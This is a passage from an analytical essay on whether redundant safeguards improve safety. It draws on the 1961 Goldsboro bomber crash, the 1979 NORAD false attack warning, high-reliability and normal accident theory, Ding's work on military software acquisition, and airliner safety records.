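Investigators from Sandia recorded the state of both bombs in *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (1961).

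| Device | Bomb whose parachute opened | Bomb that fell freely |
|---|---|---|
| Pins that kept the arming rods in place | Out | Out |
| Arming rods, which start the internal power supply | Out | Out |
| Low-voltage battery | Fired | Fired |
| Air-pressure switch | Closed | Not reported |
| Timer | Ran to the end | Ran for 12 to 15 seconds, then broke on impact |
| High-voltage battery | Fired | Did not fire |
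| Low-voltage arm/safe switch | Safe | Indicator showed "arm", but the contacts had apparently never closed |
| High-voltage safing switch | Safe | Not reported |

The bomb with the parachute came closer to exploding. According to a 1987 Sandia review quoted in *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013), a switch in the bomb sent the firing signal when the bomb hit the ground. Both the 1961 investigators and the 1987 review credit the arm/safe switch with preventing a nuclear explosion.

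Most of the other devices failed to protect the bomb because they responded only to its leaving the aircraft and falling. The crew could remove the pins by pulling a cord from the cockpit, and the bomber pulled this cord as it twisted apart. The bomb then fell, so the power came on, the pressure switch closed, the parachute opened and the timer ran, as they would have over a target. In a crash that released the bomb, these several safeguards therefore offered little more protection than one.

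Unlike the falling-bomb detectors, the arm/safe switch needed a 28-volt signal from the aircraft, which the crew would send only if they intended to use the bomb. Once the bomb was falling, the remaining risk depended almost entirely on the chance that a stray current or a blow would move the switch. If that chance was one in ten, so was the chance of a nuclear explosion, however many falling-bomb detectors the designers had added.

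Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote in a 1969 memo that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe, as quoted in Vermont Public's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* (2013). He concluded that this type of bomb was not safe enough for airborne alert, according to The Commercial Dispatch's *U.S. came close to nuclear disaster in 1961* (2013). Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had said in 1963 that only the failure of two wires to cross had averted an explosion.

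Maggelet (2013), in *Goldsboro 19 Steps Away from Detonation*, argues that the bombs were not close to exploding. He lists three switches that stopped the current in the bomb with the parachute. The 1961 findings support him on the arm/safe switch and the high-voltage safing switch, which were both safe, but contradict him on the trajectory switch, whose contacts had closed. They do not show whether the high-voltage switch would have stayed safe if the arm/safe switch had moved. Maggelet's 19 steps come from the crew's checklist, and they are a poor measure of the danger because a crash can bypass a checklist, as this one did when it pulled the pins.

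The arm/safe switch was not especially dependable either. Wellerstein quotes Sandia engineers as saying that it had moved by accident in some 30 other incidents. Maggelet accepts a similar number but points out that none of those weapons had a charged firing circuit. That is reassuring about those incidents, because other safeguards were still working, but less so about Goldsboro, where most had already been defeated. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the 30 incidents without knowing how many times the switch could have moved but did not.

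People on both sides of the debate about redundancy cite Goldsboro. The bomb might well have exploded if its designers had left out the arm/safe switch because it already had so many other safeguards. Few cases show a backup preventing a weapon accident so clearly. But the accident also showed that the safeguards were far less independent than their number suggested, so the benefit of redundancy, though large, was smaller than a calculation for independent parts would give.

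Goldsboro also helped to persuade engineers that an accident can resemble a real attack, which is why strong links need a signal of human intent. But improvement was slow. According to the National Security Archive, Sandia's experts found in the mid-1970s that they could not predict how likely any weapon in the stockpile was to explode in certain accidents, and they singled out four types for urgent attention. So during some of the years without an accidental nuclear explosion, the designers could not show that their weapons were safe enough.

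### The attack that only the computer reported

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers displayed a massive Soviet missile attack, and the same picture appeared at SAC and the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off, and the President's airborne command post took off without him. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) explains that software simulating an attack had somehow passed from a test into the live warning display. Early reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later said his staff could not reproduce the exact failure.

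The archive connects this alarm with a story in the memoirs of Robert Gates, then a White House official and later Secretary of Defense. Gates writes that a military aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone President Carter, the aide called again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, so the timing may not be exact. NORAD's officers said they had thought almost from the start that the warning was probably false.

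Those other systems were useful because they did not depend on the faulty display. Satellites could detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars could detect the missiles themselves. But the matching screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon provided no confirmation, because they all showed the output of the same computer.

Suppose officers who saw the display thought an attack and a computer fault equally likely, and the satellites would miss a large attack one time in a hundred. If the satellites detect nothing, the odds become a hundred to one in favour of a fault. The radars would add less evidence at first, because they gave about 15 minutes' warning of a missile's arrival, compared with 25 to 30 for the satellites, and would have detected nothing in the opening minutes even if the attack were real.

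Separate data helped to end the 1979 alarm, as it did the June 1980 alerts. In the 1961 communications outage, by contrast, SAC lost its separate sources together and could not tell a fault from an attack. More redundancy might even have prevented the 1979 alarm. NORAD officials had asked for an auxiliary computer to test software away from the live system, but the request failed for lack of money.

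### High-reliability theory and Sagan's reply

Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, who were among the founders of high-reliability theory, would find such a result unsurprising. Their examples included air traffic control and aircraft carriers. According to Leveson, Dulac and colleagues' summary of the research in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, these organisations had expert staff, used stable and well-understood technology, and learned from mistakes.

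They also had plenty of redundancy. Roberts distinguished technical redundancy, such as a spare computer, from personnel redundancy, such as two people assigned to the same safety check. La Porte's definition required only that something or someone could carry on if the main unit "fails or falters". Downer adds that Rochlin and colleagues criticised managers who wanted to remove such duplication in the name of efficiency. On this view, people can prevent the trouble Perrow expects from complex systems, because they notice small problems early and have the means to work around them.

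Sagan replied that a good record can hide serious weaknesses. The 1979 warning might have ended differently if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. He also doubted that the armed forces learned as well as the theory requires. According to the National Security Archive, Sagan thought officials had blamed a cheap chip or the wrong tape instead of the command system's design, and had persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof. NORAD did learn something, because it launched no fighters in June 1980, but it had not prevented further false warnings.

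Blair, the former launch officer, raised a related concern about how long leaders would wait before firing. In the late 1970s, American war plans added an option to fire missiles while an attack was still on its way. Separate sensors can correct a false warning only if leaders wait for their readings, so shortening the wait makes a false warning less likely to be caught.

Leveson and colleagues criticize both sides. They point out that Perrow put nuclear weapons and airliners in his most dangerous category, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Oil refineries and mines, which he considered less prone to such accidents, have had many. His theory therefore predicts accident rates poorly when applied to whole industries.

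Critics of high-reliability theory say its founders chose organisations with good records and then looked for what those organisations had in common. Organisations with bad records might have had the same features. The founders also observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could postpone flying in bad weather. In war, the captain may have to launch the aircraft anyway.

Leveson and colleagues argue that redundancy works well when parts fail at random and people have time to respond, but does little against a design mistake. This distinction is more useful than whether a system is complex. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander crashed even though all its parts worked, because its software registered the jolt of the landing legs unfolding as touchdown and shut off the engines. Another sensor on the same legs would probably have detected the same jolt. Leveson and colleagues regard redundancy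 as one of the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, and would rather remove the hazard, as bomber crews did when they kept the nuclear capsule separate from the rest of the bomb.

### When a second unit is worth its cost

Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, approach the subject from military planning. They note that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld thought people doing redundant tasks contributed nothing to defence, while the military historian Frederick Kagan called redundancy "inherently a virtue in war". They think the two were partly talking about different things, and separate four arrangements:

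| | The commander needs only one success | The commander can use every unit's output |
|---|---|---|
| Identical units | True redundancy: parallel communication lines | Expanded capacity: more armoured divisions |
| Different units | Mission overlap: bombers, land-based missiles and submarines | Portfolio diversification: fighters and anti-aircraft guns defending the same city |

Suppose success in a mission is worth *V*, each unit succeeds with probability *p*, and each costs *C*. (This *p* is a chance of success, unlike the *p* in the accident formula.) One unit has an expected value of *pV* − *C*. If two units are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)², or *p*(2 − *p*), so the pair is worth *p*(2 − *p*)*V* − 2*C*. The second unit is therefore worth buying when

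*p*(1 − *p*)*V* > *C*.

The left side is largest when *p* is one half. A second unit adds little if the first nearly always succeeds or if both nearly always fail. With *V* at $1 billion and *p* at 0.9, a second unit is worth buying for anything under $90 million.

Units that fail in different circumstances are even better. If the second unit always succeeds when the first fails, which is possible only when *p* is at least one half, the condition becomes (1 − *p*)*V* > *C*, and the second unit in the example is worth up to $100 million. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, bad weather limited air attacks on Iraqi armour, but American tanks could keep fighting.

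Blanken and Lepore also discuss duplication that exists for bad reasons, such as rivalry between services. In the 1950s the Air Force and the Army developed two missiles that one general thought were about as different as a Ford and a Chevrolet. But competition can give commanders information they could not get otherwise. When the Los Alamos weapons laboratory said it could not build a small, powerful warhead for the Navy's Polaris missile, its rival at Livermore offered to do it in five years and succeeded.

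Their model includes success and cost but not accidents, which can be added as an extra term. If each unit has a chance *a* of causing an accident that costs *A*, the second independent unit is worth buying only when *p*(1 − *p*)*V* > *C* + *aA*. In the example, a unit that costs $50 million is worth buying if accidents are ignored. If it also has a one in a thousand chance of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected accident cost is $100 million and the unit is no longer worth buying. Kagan may therefore be right about tanks but wrong about nuclear-armed bombers.

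One of their examples does concern wrongful action. In the early Soviet army, an order was valid only if a political commissar also signed it. This worked like a "both" rule against disloyal officers, and the commissars' control limited what officers could do.

### Ding's test of rival explanations

Political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that normal accident theory and high-reliability theory both examine weapons too late, after they have entered service. His *Machine Failing* (2024) tests a third explanation, that many military software accidents result from how governments buy software. Contractors often work from a fixed list of requirements and let operators try the product only near the end of development, when major changes are too expensive.

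Normal accident theory predicts that accidents come from surprising interactions between parts. High-reliability theory attributes them to poor training or a poor safety culture in the unit using the system. Ding's theory attributes them to known or foreseeable problems that developers did not fix because operators had too little influence on the design.

Ding finds evidence for all three in the shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655, the Patriot friendly-fire incidents and the collision of the USS *John S. McCain*, but considers his own explanation the most complete. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s, had argued for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The company did not include one, so sailors on the *Vincennes* had to compare altitude readings in their heads. Testers had already found that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation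 missiles, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor covered it in training. Before the collision, crews regularly disabled the *McCain*'s touchscreens to avoid moving the rudder by accident.

As Ding acknowledges, the false tracks that may have led to the F/A-18 shootdown fit normal accident theory better, because two radars interacted in a way that would have been difficult to discover during development. The comparison therefore does not rule out harm from redundancy, but it suggests that a poor display or an uncorrected fault can explain much of what looks like unavoidable complexity.

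Ding's contrasting case is the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. The US Air Force scheduled flights with software that its own programmers had developed with constant advice from users. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the programmers repaired it within 12 hours, testing their changes on a separate copy first. That copy was a form of redundancy, much like the test computer NORAD had requested without success before 1979.

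One successful 17-day operation is weak evidence when compared with three disasters, and all four cases are American. Ding also chose three of them because an accident had occurred, so they cannot show how often software developed in the older way works safely. One possible lesson is to start building safety-critical software before specifying what it must do, which Leveson (2019) considers nonsensical. Ding comes closer to her view on the most dangerous systems, accepting that continual revision may not suit nuclear command and control. Operators could still comment on a written specification before anybody writes the code.

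### What airliners prove

Outside weapons, the strongest evidence for redundancy comes from airliners. They have a very low accident rate, and Downer describes them as relying on redundancy throughout, even in the airframe, where other parts can carry the load if one cracks. Redundancy has sometimes failed in airliners, and Downer attributes much of their safety to designs that change slowly, but few people would feel safer in an airliner with only one engine, one pilot and one hydraulic system.

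Airlines fly so often that they can observe their backups at work. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, and one engine failure occurs per 100,000 hours of flight. The airlines would see 30 engine failures a year. If the aircraft landed safely every time on the remaining engines, engineers would have 30 recorded cases of a backup preventing a possible disaster. If any aircraft did not land safely, they would soon know that something was wrong.

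Investigators also publish detailed reports on airline crashes, so a manufacturer in one country can learn from an accident in another. Armed forces, however, keep many of their accidents secret. The public did not see Jones's memo on Goldsboro until 44 years after he wrote it, and saw some of the 1961 technical findings only in 2014.

Airlines also rarely have an enemy trying to defeat their backups. Volcanic ash can stop all four of a plane's engines by chance, but an opponent in war can search for a weakness that several sensors share, attack it at the worst moment, and change tactics once engineers have fixed it. Commanders in combat must also accept risks that an airline could avoid by cancelling a flight.

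Airliners and weapons also need different kinds of redundancy. An airliner in flight must keep working to stay safe, so a second engine that can keep it flying alone prevents accidents. A warhead is usually safest when it does nothing, so it needs several locks that must all open before it can detonate. The airline safety record is therefore much better evidence for backups to a ship's steering or a bomber's hydraulics than for a second sensor that can trigger an attack by itself.

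### Why the benefits are hard to count

When a safeguard works, there is often nothing to report. If one technician notices a loose cable that another would have caught anyway, probably neither writes about it. Investigators study the accidents in which safeguards failed, so the written record tends to make redundancy look worse than it is. But secrecy can also hide failures, and an organisation that wants to defend its safety record may describe a lucky escape as proof that its system worked.

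The close calls that become public can support either side of the debate, and a single escape is weak evidence of whether luck or good defences prevented an accident. If the last switch at Goldsboro had a one in two chance of failing, it would have held half the time, and if the chance was one in a thousand, it would almost always have held. Because it held, the safer estimate is only about twice as credible, relative to the other, as it was before.

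Even the full record of 32 accidents is weak evidence about very small risks. If each accident had carried a 2% chance of a nuclear explosion, the United States would have had a slightly better than even chance of avoiding one. At 9%, that chance of avoiding one would have been about one in 20. Several of the accidents also involved weapons without their nuclear capsules, so the useful record is even shorter. Confirming the one-in-a-million standard with 95% confidence from experience alone would take about three million accidents without an explosion.

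Comparing similar American weapons with and without a particular backup reveals little about whether the backup prevented accidents. Plummer and Greenwood report that in 1998 the oldest weapons in the stockpile still lacked strong links that respond to coded signals, while newer ones had them. But all 32 accidents happened by 1980, and routine airborne alert had ended in 1968, so there were too few accidents afterwards to show much difference between the two groups. Because the flights had ended, the later record also can't be credited to strong links alone.

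Laboratories can burn, crush and electrify individual locks to learn how they fail, but Donnell thinks no number of destructive tests could cover every possible accident. Better records would help with the accidents that tests miss, as Bunn argued in his reply to Sagan about guards. In 1959 Carl Carlson, a physicist at Sandia, had to gather accident data from armed services that were reluctant to provide it. He recommended that the Pentagon report every accident and incident to the Atomic Energy Commission, including those in which the safeguards had worked.
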